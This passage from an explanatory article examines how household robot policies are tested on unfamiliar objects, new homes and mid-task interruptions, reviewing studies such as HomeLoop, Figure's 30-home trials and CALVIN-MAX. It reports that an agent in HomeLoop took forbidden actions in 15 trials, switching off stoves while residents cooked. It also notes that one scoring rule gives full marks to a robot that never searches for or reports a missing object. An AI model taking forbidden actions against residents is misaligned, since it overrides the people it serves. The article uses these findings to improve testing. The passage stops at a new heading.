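Removing the web data barely changed success with familiar kinds of objects but cut success with unfamiliar kinds from 94% to 74%. Physical Intelligence suspects that the web data taught the model what such objects are. The web data included extra labeled images of household objects, so the full model had very likely seen a picture of a lighter or a funnel. The result is better read as a claim that the robot could put away things that no robot in its training data had handled. That is still useful to owners, since most of their objects will be common on the web.

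The success rate was 94% on unfamiliar objects and 83% on familiar ones. This doesn't show that unfamiliar objects are easier, because the two tests used different objects and only the familiar test included the sink. The 94% also comes from only five objects, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials for them. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures.

### Choosing the object and handling it

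The table has two columns for each group of objects because a robot can fail in two ways. It can go for the wrong object, or it can go for the right one and then drop it. The overall success rate is

P(success) = P(right object) × P(finishes the job, given the right object)

Trained without the fixed-arm data, the robot chose the right unfamiliar object 33% of the time and put it away 31% of the time. It finished about 94% of the trials in which it chose correctly (31/33), so nearly all its failures came from not choosing the right object. Trained without the laboratory data, it chose correctly 67% of the time but finished only 73% of those trials (49/67). The success rates alone, 31% and 49%, don't show that these two versions need different fixes.

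*FIT-MAC* (2026) illustrates both failures with bowls. In one trial, the instruction named the bowl next to the cookie box, but the robot successfully grasped the bowl next to the ramekin instead. In another, the robot identified the correct bowl but repeatedly failed to grasp it.

Several studies suggest that current systems are better at choosing what to do than at handling objects. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that most policies built on vision-language models moved towards the correct goal in 80% to 100% of cases, but completed the task far less often. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) separates choosing from handling by letting a model move simulated objects directly along a path it has chosen, without an arm. Across 210 trials, the model succeeded considerably more often this way than when it had to use the arm.

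The balance can shift after retraining, though. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retrained π0.5 on 30 demonstrations per task and tested it on a real robot arm that had to put a named object in a named container. Their own method, also called APT, first trains the movement-producing part of the network without instructions, so that it can't learn to ignore them.

| Condition | Retrained π0.5 | APT |
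|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Unseen objects | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Unseen objects and containers | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unseen objects, containers and surroundings | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

The retrained π0.5 sometimes failed to pick up an unseen object and sometimes took the wrong one. In a harder version, with other objects close around the target, it often confused objects of similar colour, such as an aubergine and grapes. Xu and colleagues give only a combined success rate, which does not show how much each error contributed.

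Success with unseen objects was 55% in this test and 94% at Physical Intelligence. Both results could be right, because the robots, objects and training all differed. The retraining may also have weakened what the model had learned from the web. This matters to buyers because a name such as "π0.5" can cover many trained versions of a model, and a score applies only to the version tested.

Other recent results agree with APT's. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a policy called VLAct put an unfamiliar cube or egg in a cup in 90% of trials, compared with 65% for a version without the extra pretraining. When the developers replaced every object in a table-clearing task, the version without it often missed objects or couldn't recover from a bad grasp. However, they ran only ten trials per task and were testing their own method.

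### When the object is replaced, hidden or missing

In the tests described so far, the named object was always on the table. At home, the rabbit may be in a closed drawer or at a grandparent's house, and the robot may reach for it anyway, as the arm did when the salad dressing was missing. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policy starts its grasp without checking that the object is there.

In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) tested robot planning in seven simulated household jobs. They replaced objects with acceptable substitutes, removed them, hid them in closed furniture or added distracting ones. They also varied whether the robot started with correct, incomplete or outdated information about where things were. In one case, its memory listed a water jug on the dining table, but the jug was in the fridge.

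One study compared three planners, all built on the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, over 1,350 trials. ReAct, the simplest, uses the model to choose one action at a time and takes in new images and feedback after each action. It completed 45.3% of the jobs. VLM-TAMP, which combines the model with a classical planner, completed 32%, and Tru-POMDP, which keeps a weighted list of guesses about where things might be, completed 33%.

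To measure wasted effort as well, they multiplied the partial credit by a penalty for extra actions:

score = C × A_ref / max(A, A_ref)

Here C is the partial credit, A is the number of actions the robot attempted and A_ref is the number a person needed. A robot that meets every requirement but takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 0.5.

Hidden and missing objects lowered this score for all three planners. ReAct lost 18.8 percentage points when objects were hidden and 14.0 when they were missing. In some of its failed trials with missing objects, it kept returning to places it had already searched. Substitutes had no consistent effect. ReAct lost 1.1 points, Tru-POMDP lost 12.7 and VLM-TAMP gained 9.9, for reasons that remain unclear. As in LongAct, the simulator carried out the chosen actions, so these results concern only the planners' decisions.

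If the object really is missing, no robot can complete the job as given. The best it can do is look in the likely places, tell the owner what it couldn't find and finish everything else. Reporting the problem can also be much safer than guessing, for example when a wrong guess would mean bringing someone the wrong pill bottle.

Muriki and colleagues describe this as the desirable response, and they drop the impossible requirements from the score so that the robot doesn't lose credit for them. But a robot that never looks for the missing object or mentions it can then get full marks, as long as it does the rest efficiently. A stricter test would also require the robot, in each trial with a missing object, to check a list of places fixed in advance and to correctly report which object is missing.

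Testers should also mix these trials with trials in which the object is hidden but present. Suppose there are ten of each. A robot that glances around and always reports the rabbit missing would be right in all ten trials without it, but would find none of the hidden rabbits. A robot that never stops searching might find every hidden rabbit but fail all ten trials without one. Both average 50%, so testers should keep the two rates separate. They must also decide beforehand which substitutes count. Another blue mug may be fine for coffee, but Emma may not accept another stuffed rabbit at bedtime.

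### What 20 new mugs say about glassware

Suppose a developer draws 20 mugs at random from a large shop's catalogue, checks that none is in the robot data, and freezes the policy. The robot puts 19 of them in the cupboard. This supports the claim that the robot would succeed with roughly 95% of the mugs in that catalogue under the same conditions, with a margin of error that depends on the number of mugs tested. If the developer had taken the mugs from the office kitchen instead, the result would describe the sort of mug that people bring to that office.

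Neither sample contains a wine glass. A wine glass has a thin stem instead of a handle, its transparent edges are hard to find in a camera image, and it can break under a grip that a mug easily survives. Suppose now that 60% of the drinking vessels in a home are mugs and 40% are glasses. If the robot succeeds with a share g of the glasses, its overall success rate is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × g = 0.57 + 0.4g

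which can lie anywhere between 57% and 97%. Testing 2,000 mugs would pin down the 0.95 very precisely and leave that range almost as wide as before, whereas even a few glasses would start to narrow it. A developer who wants to claim that a robot can put away "drinking vessels" therefore has to list the kinds that people own, draw test objects from each kind and report the results for mugs and glasses separately.

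## What happens when the furniture moves or the home is new?

A robot that can handle every toy still has to reach each one. During training, the sofa may always have stood against the wall with the basket at its left end, but someone can move the sofa or the basket while the toys stay the same.

### From a moved toy to a new home

The smallest change is to move the objects. Suppose the robot's arm can reach 70 centimetres. A rabbit on the front edge of the sofa is 50 centimetres away, but in the back corner it is 90. The robot then has to lean over or step closer, and the armrest may hide half the rabbit from the camera. Some policies fail even when the new position is within easy reach, as the arm trained on a single layout did.

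The robot's starting position can also change while the room stays the same. If the robot faces five degrees off its usual direction, a movement that used to end on a toy 70 centimetres ahead ends about 6 centimetres to one side, which is enough to miss a small block. Everything in the camera image shifts too. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, changing the robot's starting position and direction by a few centimetres and degrees lowered GR00T's success rate. A tidying robot faces this change each time it walks up to the sofa, because it never stops in quite the same place twice.

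Moving the furniture also makes navigation harder. Figure lists narrow paths between furniture as one reason living rooms are difficult. Suppose the robot needs a gap of 60 centimetres and usually walks through one of 70 between the sofa and the coffee table. If someone pushes the sofa forward by 15 centimetres, the gap becomes too narrow. The robot then has to go round the table and approach the basket from the far side, a view that may never have occurred in training. Any record it keeps of where things are is also out of date.

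The record does not help in another room of the same home, where the surfaces have different heights and toys may lie under a bed instead of on a sofa. A robot that learned to bend down to a seat 45 centimetres high may be unable to reach into a 20-centimetre gap.

A new home changes all of this at once, and it can also make a task impossible. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,100 simulated homes, built from the floor plans of real Swiss apartments, to check which of 20 tasks a particular robot could attempt in each. About a third of the home-task combinations were unusable because the home lacked something the task required or the robot couldn't reach or carry what it needed. The median home allowed 15 of the 20 tasks. A better policy wouldn't make the other five possible, so testers should record them separately from the robot's mistakes.

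A larger change isn't always harder for the robot. An unfamiliar living room with wide paths and a low, open basket may be easier than the training room with the sofa pushed forward.

### One change at a time or all at once

A tester who moves only the sofa can attribute a drop in success to that move. A new home changes many things at once, which makes the cause of a drop harder to identify, but it lets the tester measure how well the robot handles a real combination of changes.

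It is tempting to run only the separate tests and add up the damage. Suppose that a robot tidies rooms with these success rates:

| | Familiar toys | New toys |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar room | 90% | 80% |
| New room | 75% | 40% |

New toys alone cost 10 percentage points and a new room alone costs 15. If the two losses simply added up, the robot would succeed in

90 − 10 − 15 = 65%

of trials with new toys in a new room. Its actual rate is 40%, so the combination costs another 25 points. Perhaps the new toys are dark and the new room has a dark rug, so that the robot can't find them there, although it found them easily on the pale rug at the laboratory. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction (which has nothing to do with people interacting with the robot). Separate tests can't reveal it, however many trials the tester runs.

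Testing every combination of changes soon takes too long. Five changes that are each present or absent make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If each combination gets 20 trials and each trial takes 15 minutes, including the time to mess up the room again, the full test takes 640 trials and 160 hours. Testing the five changes one at a time, plus the familiar condition, takes 120 trials and 30 hours.

One approach that takes less work is to start in the new home and restore familiar conditions one at a time. In the example, the tester could bring the familiar toys to the new room and see success rise from 40% to 75%. The unfamiliar toys would then account for 35 percentage points of the loss in that room, compared with only 10 in the laboratory. The tester could next start the robot closer to the basket or clear a wider path. This method finds causes under the conditions the owner cares about, but only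 for things that someone can carry or push, so it can't test the effect of a narrow doorway.

### How many homes does a policy have to train in?

If a policy trained in one room learns where the sofa stands, the obvious remedy is to train it in many rooms. In its π0.5 experiments, Physical Intelligence measured how much this helps. It trained versions of the policy on data that mobile robots had collected in different numbers of locations, from 3 to 104, then tested them in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the data.

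A version trained on data from more locations would normally also have more data, which could improve it regardless of the number of locations. The company therefore set the length of training so that each version saw the same number of distinct samples. It then scored each version, with partial credit, on putting dishes in a sink, putting things in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed.

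Average scores generally rose with the number of locations. For comparison, the company trained another version on robot data from the test homes themselves. This allows a rough estimate of what it costs a policy not to know a home:

cost of a new home = score after training in that home − score after training only in other homes

With 104 locations, the difference nearly disappeared. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to sell a robot that works on arrival, because collecting data in each customer's home would be slow and expensive.

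Two versions can score equally well and both still leave a plate on the counter, so equal scores don't show that the robot was reliable. Nor do they show that about 100 homes are enough for any policy. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of π0.5's examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as fixed arms, laboratory robots and the web. When the company left these sources out, the scores fell considerably, even for a version trained on data from the test homes. Varied homes seem to have helped a policy that had already learned a lot about objects and movements. A developer without data from those other sources might collect examples in 104 homes and get a much worse result.

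The company made these comparisons in mock rooms, where it could repeat the starting conditions, and also ran the robot in three real homes. It tested its own policy, and nobody outside the company has checked the scores.

### The same agent in ten other homes

HomeLoop shows in more detail what can change between one home and the next. Each task starts with a signal from a device, such as a doorbell or smoke alarm, or a message from a resident, who may want a pair of glasses or a mug. A vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and produces text) then chooses actions for the robot and the home's connected devices. A task counts as a success only if every required condition holds and the agent has done nothing forbidden. For example, when a smoke alarm goes off, the agent must leave the stove on if the smoke comes from someone cooking, but switch it off and call the emergency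 services if the smoke comes from a burning pan.

ElMallah and colleagues ran six models in one hand-designed house. The best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model with public weights, succeeded in 11 tasks in one run and 10 in the other. They then placed the Gemma agent in ten more homes from different sites.

For these homes, 191 combinations of home and task met the basic requirements. A scripted agent with full knowledge of the simulation tried them all and succeeded in 174. Only these 174 counted, so Gemma couldn't fail merely because a task was impossible.

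Gemma succeeded in 73 of the 174 (42.0%). If it had achieved the same result on each task as in the main house, it would have succeeded in 105 (60.3%). It lost 40 successes and gained 8. Converting the percentages for each group of tasks into counts gives:

| Group of tasks | Home–task pairs | Expected from the main house | Succeeded in the further homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and leak alarms | 68 | 48 | 32 |
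| Finding and moving things | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Doorbells and doors | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| Fall alerts | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Chores | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Alarms account for 16 of the net loss of 32 successes, and requests to find or move things account for the other 16. Finding a mug might understandably be harder in an unfamiliar home. The losses on alarms are more surprising, because the right response to a burning pan is the same in every kitchen.

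Some of these losses came from a change in what the agent chose to do. It took a forbidden action in 15 of the trials in the further homes and in none of its main runs in the original house. Its behaviour with a resident at the stove changed most. In the original house, it left the cook alone in both runs, but it switched off the stove in seven of the eight further homes where it faced this task. A tester who had seen only the original house would have thought the agent was cautious and didn't interfere with residents' cooking.

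One weakness of the comparison is that the 105 expected successes come from a single run of each task in the main house. Each result is the baseline for up to ten homes, so a lucky success would count up to ten times. However, Gemma's two runs in the main house agreed on 19 of the 20 tasks. The exception was a pan heating on the stove, and luck on that task could explain at most ten of the 40 lost successes. The drop is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

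The ten homes also suited the robot unusually well. They met the basic requirements for 191 of 200 combinations, compared with about two thirds across the whole collection. If the 17 combinations that the scripted agent couldn't complete counted as failures, Gemma's success rate would be 38%. That figure is closer to what owners would experience, since they can't exclude the tasks that their home makes impossible.

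The rooms, furniture and camera views all changed at once, so it is unclear from these results why Gemma began switching off stoves. In the main house, ElMallah and colleagues tested one change on its own by removing the fixed cameras, which many real homes lack. Astra and Gemma had each handled a false doorbell alarm correctly in both runs with those cameras, but both models failed in both runs without them, although the robot could have used its own camera. A similar test with only the kitchen rearranged might explain Gemma's behavior with the stove.

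The simulation also makes the task easier. The robot's body follows its planned path exactly, objects don't slip from its hand, the software supplies the names of visible objects, and the world pauses while the model computes. Astra and the other four models were not tested in the ten additional homes, so the drop may be larger or smaller for them.

### Figure's 30 rented homes

Figure tested a real humanoid in homes where it hadn't trained. On 17 September 2026, the company published results for Helix 2.5, the model behind the toy test. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that the robot was doing tasks there without any new training. The results come from Figure alone, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they haven't been independently peer reviewed.

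The robot's three routines were collecting 13 to 15 toys, folding towels and making beds. According to Infobae, a towel counted as folded if its four corners came within an inch of meeting, and the robot had three minutes per towel. To make the bed, it had to move two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet. It had one minute for each pillow and each side. Figure set these rules before the trials and reports that the evaluation was blind.

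PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes the set-up. Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the experiment. An AI model searched the three routines' data for these objects, and people reviewed its findings. The sofas, beds and surfaces for folding belonged to the homes. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in any position and messed up the bedding.

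Figure trained a separate policy for each routine from the same base model, so the test doesn't involve a single policy that can tidy, fold and make beds on request. The training demonstrations came from other places. Figure chose one version of each policy without using results from the 30 homes, then used it without changes in all of them. The rules against partial credit and safety interventions applied to all three routines.

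PyTorchKR also copies the results from Figure's chart. Each policy had 140 trials per routine:

| Routine | Successes without pretraining | Successes with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Collecting the toys | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
| All 420 trials | 35 (8%) | 237 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the total without pretraining, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. Press reports use both numbers.)

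An average of 56% is respectable for complete jobs in unfamiliar homes, but results varied widely between routines. The robot made two in three beds, but in most living rooms it left at least one toy out of the basket or ran out of time. The number of toys explains part of this difference. If each toy were an independent attempt, clearing all 14 in 40% of trials would imply a success rate of about 94% per toy, because 0.937¹⁴ ≈ 0.40. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel. Individual toys may therefore have been easier than individual towels, but there were more of them.

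#### What pretraining changed

Pretraining is the general training a model gets before it learns a particular job. Figure used Index for this, its own collection of recordings of people doing everyday things. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, explains that people make the recordings with a phone app and wearable cameras. One set of policies started from a model trained on Index, and the other from random numbers. Everything else stayed the same, including the network design, training settings, demonstrations of the three routines and trial procedure.

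This comparison is well designed to measure the effect of pretraining on Index, and a gap of 202 successes in 420 trials is far too large to be due to luck. However, "six times better" exaggerates the difference an observer would have noticed. For toys, success rose eightfold, but the implied success rate per toy rose from about 81% to 94%. On average, the robot would have left about one toy behind instead of almost three.

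The policy without pretraining is also a weak baseline, because even Helix 02, Figure's previous model, started from a pretrained vision-language model. The 9% measures Figure's own design without pretraining, so it doesn't estimate how a competitor's robot would do. To find out whether pretraining on recordings of people works better than other kinds of pretraining, Figure would have to run the same test with a policy that started from a vision-language model or from other robots' data.

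Index may have helped with these particular chores as well as with movement in general. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that none of the test tasks made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. Even that share could be many hours of video, because by September Index was receiving about 35 minutes of new video every second, or 50,400 hours a day. A 1.9% share of one day's recordings would be over 900 hours, more than twice the 400 hours of mobile-robot data behind π0.5. The search for duplicate objects covered only the demonstrations of the three routines, so Index could also have included the same make of towel.

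The variety of homes in Index could be just as important. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, every 1,000 hours of recordings include 116 different environments. Physical Intelligence sent robots to about 100 locations for this variety, whereas Figure gets it from people who film their own housework. Figure's results fit the idea that a policy works better in new homes after learning from many others, but they don't isolate the effect of the homes, because the policy without Index also lacked the movements and objects in the recordings.

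Figure also trained four models on different amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Errors in predicting the robot's next movements fell so regularly as the data increased that the company could forecast the error of the model trained on the most data from the errors of the others. But these errors were measured on recorded data, so they can't show how many more beds the robot would make with twice the data. π0.5's experiment is more informative here because it measured actual housework in unfamiliar rooms.

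#### How much the new homes mattered

Another comparison comes closer to measuring how much a new home lowers the success rate. Figure reports that Helix 2.5, using half as much task data, matched the success rate of Helix 02, which had learned the same tasks from data collected where it was tested. If the two rates really were similar, Helix 02 also failed often in a place it knew, so some of Helix 2.5's 183 failures would have happened in a familiar home too.

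But the two models differed both in their pretraining and in where they learned the tasks. A better model could have made up for the difficulty of the new homes, in which case the comparison would show neither effect. Figure could separate the effects by training a version of Helix 2.5 on demonstrations from a few of the 30 homes and comparing it with the existing version in those homes, as Physical Intelligence did.

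The homes also differed in their sofas, beds, floors and free space, and the toys and bedding were new to the robot in every home. The average success rate therefore doesn't show how much of the robot's trouble came from the objects and how much from the layout. Testing some familiar toys in the same homes would have been a useful check and taken little extra work.

A result for each home would help even more. 爱范儿 reports that Adcock and Corey Lynch, who leads Figure's AI work, stress that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. With 420 trials, each of the 30 homes had 14 on average. If every trial had a 56% chance of success, the chance of any home having no successes would be about 0.03%. The claim rules out a home where nothing works, but the robot could still have succeeded only once or twice in 14 trials in some homes. The 140 trials of each routine also can't have been split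 evenly among 30 homes. If the easier homes had more trials, the average would be too high for a typical home. Because some homes are easier than others, the margin of error depends on the number of homes as well as the number of trials.

Adcock also posted four hours of video from the homes. The video lets outsiders see the robot at work, but it averages about 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials. A full record would be much longer, because folding four towels took more than five minutes in one of Figure's demonstrations.

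All 30 homes were rentals in one region. Homes elsewhere may have smaller rooms, different beds or floors that are harder to walk on, and a rental may hold less clutter than a house where a family has lived for years. Figure cautions that it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News.

The published rules also give no sign that people deliberately interfered during the trials, although they don't rule it out. In a demonstration described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), staff throw things around a room and a person hands the robot the basket. The robot misses the last object, changes its angle and tries again. Being able to retry is useful, but the object was still where the robot had last seen it. The task would have been harder if someone had moved the object to a shelf.

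## What happens when something changes in the middle of the task?

An interruption happens while the robot is working. As it puts toys away in the living room, someone may push the basket aside, a dog may run off with the stuffed rabbit, or the owner may tell it to put the toys in the chest instead.

### What an interruption can change

Testers can sort interruptions by what they change:

| What changes | Example while the robot collects toys | What the robot now has to do |
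|---|---|---|
| An object | Someone moves the basket, tips it over or takes a toy away | Find the object again or do without it |
| Progress | A child takes the rabbit back out of the basket | Repeat a finished step |
| The robot | A block slips from the gripper, or someone bumps the arm | Regain its grip or position |
| Sensing | The camera on the wrist stops sending images | Work with the remaining cameras or stop |
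| The shared space | A person kneels between the robot and the basket | Wait, go round or back away |
| The instruction | The owner says "pause", "carry on" or "use the chest instead" | Hold still, resume or change the goal |

The cause matters less, because the robot has to find the basket again whether a child or a dog knocked it away. One event can also belong in several rows. For example, a child who takes the rabbit out has moved an object and undone a step, and is probably standing within reach of the arm.

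### What recovery demands

The robot first has to notice that something is wrong. A moved basket is easy to see in the next image, but a lost grip can take some measuring. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiMuRe*, describe a recovery system that compares how far the gripper and the object have moved since the grasp:

mismatch = ‖movement of the object − movement of the gripper‖

Suppose the gripper has travelled 20 centimetres towards the basket but the rabbit has moved only 3 centimetres the same way. The mismatch is 17 centimetres, far above the limit of 3.5, so the system no longer counts the rabbit as held. The system makes this comparison only after the gripper has moved more than 2.5 centimetres, so it can't detect a slip instantly.

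After something changes, the robot may still be making movements it computed for the old scene. If it plans 50 movements at a time and completes every batch, a change at a random moment leaves it with about 25 outdated movements still to make, on average.

The robot then has to work out which steps are still done. If seven toys were in the basket and the child takes one out, the other six are still put away, and the robot shouldn't start again from the beginning. Next it has to correct the problem and continue the original job. A robot that puts the rabbit back and then stops, with half the toys still on the rug, has corrected the problem but hasn't recovered. Sometimes the robot should stop safely instead, for example when someone has a hand in the basket. Stopping safely can require action, because a robot holding a glass over someone's foot shouldn't simply switch off.

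A robot can sometimes recover without correctly diagnosing what went wrong. Yi and colleagues could independently identify the first fault in 161 of 801 simulated trials. Their system responded to 126 of these faults (78%) but correctly named the fault and the object's role in only 57 (35%). In the 57 trials where the target object had changed, for instance by moving, the system never diagnosed the fault correctly, but it responded in 34 and went on to complete the task in 28. It often succeeded by adjusting to the object's current position.

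### Giving each trial the same past

Interruptions are fairer when the tester times them by the robot's progress, for example by pushing the basket aside when the gripper first comes close to a toy. If the tester instead pushes it aside 20 seconds into every trial, a fast robot may already have put a toy away while a slow one is still reaching for it, so the two robots face different interruptions.

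Two trials with the same robot can also differ before anyone makes a change. If the robot already had a poor grip on the rabbit when someone moved the basket, its failure is weak evidence of how it handles a moved basket. To address this in simulation, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, first run a task without interference. They then repeat exactly the same movements up to the chosen moment, make one change and let the policy continue.

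This comparison still mixes two effects, however. A basket that ends up behind the sofa is harder to reach even if it was there all along, and the robot may suffer further because the basket moved while it was on its way. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, separates them with a third run. The tests use CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm carries out five short instructions in a row. All three runs are identical until one of those instructions begins:

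1. In the unchanged run, nothing happens.
2. In the early run, the change is in place as the instruction begins.
3. In the mid-motion run, the same change arrives while the robot is moving, by default when the gripper comes within 6 centimetres of the object.

If S stands for the success rate on that instruction, the total loss splits into

S_mid − S_unchanged = (S_early − S_unchanged) + (S_mid − S_early)

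The first bracket is the performance lost by working in the changed world. The second is the effect of the change's timing, which is negative if a change mid-motion hurts the robot's performance and positive if the progress it made before the change helps.

Even in a simulator, testers need to check that runs replay accurately before trusting such a comparison. CALVIN drifts by up to a centimetre when it reloads a saved scene, so Pakdamansavoji replayed every run from the start. Of 293 control runs with no change, 283 reproduced the original exactly and 290 had the same outcome for every instruction. Testers can't replay a trial this precisely in a real living room, but they can use the same trigger each time, choose at random which trials to interrupt, and run more trials.

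### Does it matter when the change arrives?

Pakdamansavoji tested each of ten policies on 1,526 cases set aside while forming the hypotheses. In 1,377 of them, the change affected the objects or the robot's view. The policies completed the instruction in 69.9% of these cases when nothing changed, 60.5% when the change came early and 63.0% when it came mid-motion. Mid-motion changes lowered every policy's completion rate, by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points.

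These averages understate the effect of an actual change because they include cases in which the planned change never happened. The change took place in only 45% to 81% of cases, depending on the policy; in the others, the robot had often already failed an earlier instruction. Those cases keep their original outcome, so the loss per actual change is 1.2 to 2.2 times the policy's average.

The effect of timing depended on the kind of change:

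| Kind of change | Effect of timing, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual (camera position, image noise, lighting, textures, distracting objects) | +5.4 | +4.3 to +6.4 |
| Physical (moved target or destination, obstacle, pushed arm, lost grip) | −0.6 | −2.2 to +0.9 |
| Perceptual minus physical | +6.0 | +4.1 to +7.9 |

Perceptual changes still lowered performance, but by 5.4 points less when they occurred mid-motion than when they were present from the start. The timing of physical changes made no detectable difference, although the interval allows for an extra drop of up to 2.2 points. The gap between the two kinds of change was positive for all ten policies but statistically significant for only four individually, so it describes the group better than any one policy.

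A head start would explain the perceptual result. If the image turns noisy when the gripper is already 6 centimetres from the block, the robot has little left to do with bad images. Pakdamansavoji tested this by returning the arm and the policy's memory to where they had been at the start of the instruction, while keeping the perceptual change in place. All ten policies then did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse than in the mid-motion run, so the benefit disappeared.

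A stricter version of the test required the rewound run to come within 3 points of the early run, and only three policies passed. However, the rewound robots had less time, because the steps they had used before the change still counted toward the limit. When Pakdamansavoji gave the early run the same shorter limit, nine of the ten gaps shrank to less than 2 points. This check came after the main tests, but it makes the head start a convincing explanation for most of the benefit.

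A head start doesn't help in the same way when the target moves. Most of the robots that failed after a move seem to have reacted to the change and then failed at the reach or the grasp. The gripper usually turned towards the new position within a few steps, in both successes and failures. It passed through the old position in only 27 of 150 failures, so few of them seem to come from a robot that kept reaching there, like the arm that grasped at the missing salad dressing.

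A new instruction may be the only case in which a robot's earlier progress makes it do worse. In a smaller, exploratory set of 230 cases, changing the goal mid-motion reduced performance by 9.4 points more than giving the new goal at the start (95% interval 3.6 to 16.4). For example, a robot taking toys to the basket may already be halfway to the wrong place when the owner decides they should go in the chest.

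A change also lowers success on the next instruction. Among cases in which a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one after a change. The timing of the change made little difference. Where the policy completed the affected instruction in all three runs, success on the next one was 85.5% with no change, 78.0% with an early change and 77.5% with a change mid-motion. A tester who ends the trial once the robot has put away the moved toy would miss this drop.

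#### Larger losses in LIBERO-MAX

LIBERO-MAX has 8,000 pairs of runs, 1,000 for each of eight changes, and all fourteen policies lost between 11.0 and 25.7 points. These are results for five of them, with the losses in percentage points:

| Policy | Success without change | Success with change | Loss when target or destination moves | Loss when camera shifts or image turns noisy | Loss when lighting, textures or clutter change | Loss when an obstacle appears |
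|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 26.6 | 19.3 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| π0.5 | 79.7% | 65.7% | 24.2 | 23.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 69.3% | 50.0% | 45.0 | 24.6 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| X-VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | 52.4 | 43.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 21.2 | 16.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The losses are larger than in CALVIN-MAX, but the two sets of results are consistent because CALVIN scores each short instruction separately and more of its planned changes never took place.

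In LIBERO-MAX, moving the target or the destination mid-task did the most damage for most policies. In CALVIN-MAX, physical changes hurt about as much when they were there from the start as when they happened mid-task. Together, these results suggest that a moved toy is hard for these policies mainly because it is in a new place, and less because it moved while they were working. If so, training with more varied layouts should also help with this kind of interruption. Nobody has yet shown this with the same policies and tasks in both tests.

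Taking images more often doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues varied how many movements the policies made between images in 800 of the pairs. This changed the success rates, but at every setting the policies did worse with an interruption than without one. In CALVIN-MAX, four policies took a new image before every movement, and two of them had among the largest losses, 9.7 and 9.9 points.

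### When the robot has to redo a step

A robot can also interrupt its own task, by dropping the rabbit or knocking over the basket. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,000 situations in which a simulated robot has gone off course, half in LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, another simulator. Many come from failed trials of existing policies. For others, the team added random errors to the robot's movements or had a person steer the arm off course. In each test, the simulator replays the movements that led to the situation, then the policy takes over with the original instruction and a full new time limit.

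In the LIBERO part, the UnifoLM policy succeeded in 98.83% of trials from normal starting positions but only 48.00% from these situations. π0.5 succeeded less often from normal positions (94.17%) but recovered in 64.40% of trials, the highest rate of the six policies. Someone choosing between these two policies by their scores in undisturbed trials would have picked the one that recovered less often.

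Li and colleagues had four policies try each situation five times and kept only situations with between 2 and 18 successes in the 20 trials. They also left out situations that the robot could no longer fix. UnifoLM's 48% therefore doesn't mean that it recovers from about half of its mistakes. The scores are more informative for comparing policies than for estimating how often each one recovers.

In RoboTwin, policies recovered in 15% to 20% of the situations taken from their own failed trials, while other policies recovered in 58% to 70% of the same situations. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because a situation was included only if the original policy had failed there. The other policies' success shows that recovery was often possible.

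Each policy in RoboRecover starts with no memory of earlier events, so the test can't show whether a robot that has a record of putting the rabbit away would detect that someone took it out again. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this with real robots in *PRTS*. PRTS is a vision-language-action model also trained to estimate how likely the robot is to reach the goal from its current state. The four jobs tested were throwing away paper, putting shoes in a box, placing a block and assembling gears.

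In the block task, a person moved the block before the robot could grasp it, took it back to the start while the robot was carrying it, and later returned it to the start after the robot had placed it correctly. In the gear task, a person moved one gear back after all three were in place. The team reports that PRTS consistently recovered and finished the job. π0 mostly carried on with a fixed sequence of movements. π0.5 could follow a block that moved before the grasp, but it often treated the job as complete after someone had undone a finished step.

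The PRTS team ran only about five trials per task, calls them qualitative stress tests, and gives no table of success rates. Even five recoveries out of five would be weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that recovers only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of achieving that (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). People also interfered by hand, so the three models didn't face exactly the same interruptions. The trials are most useful for showing what kinds of failure to look for in a larger test.

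### Losing a camera

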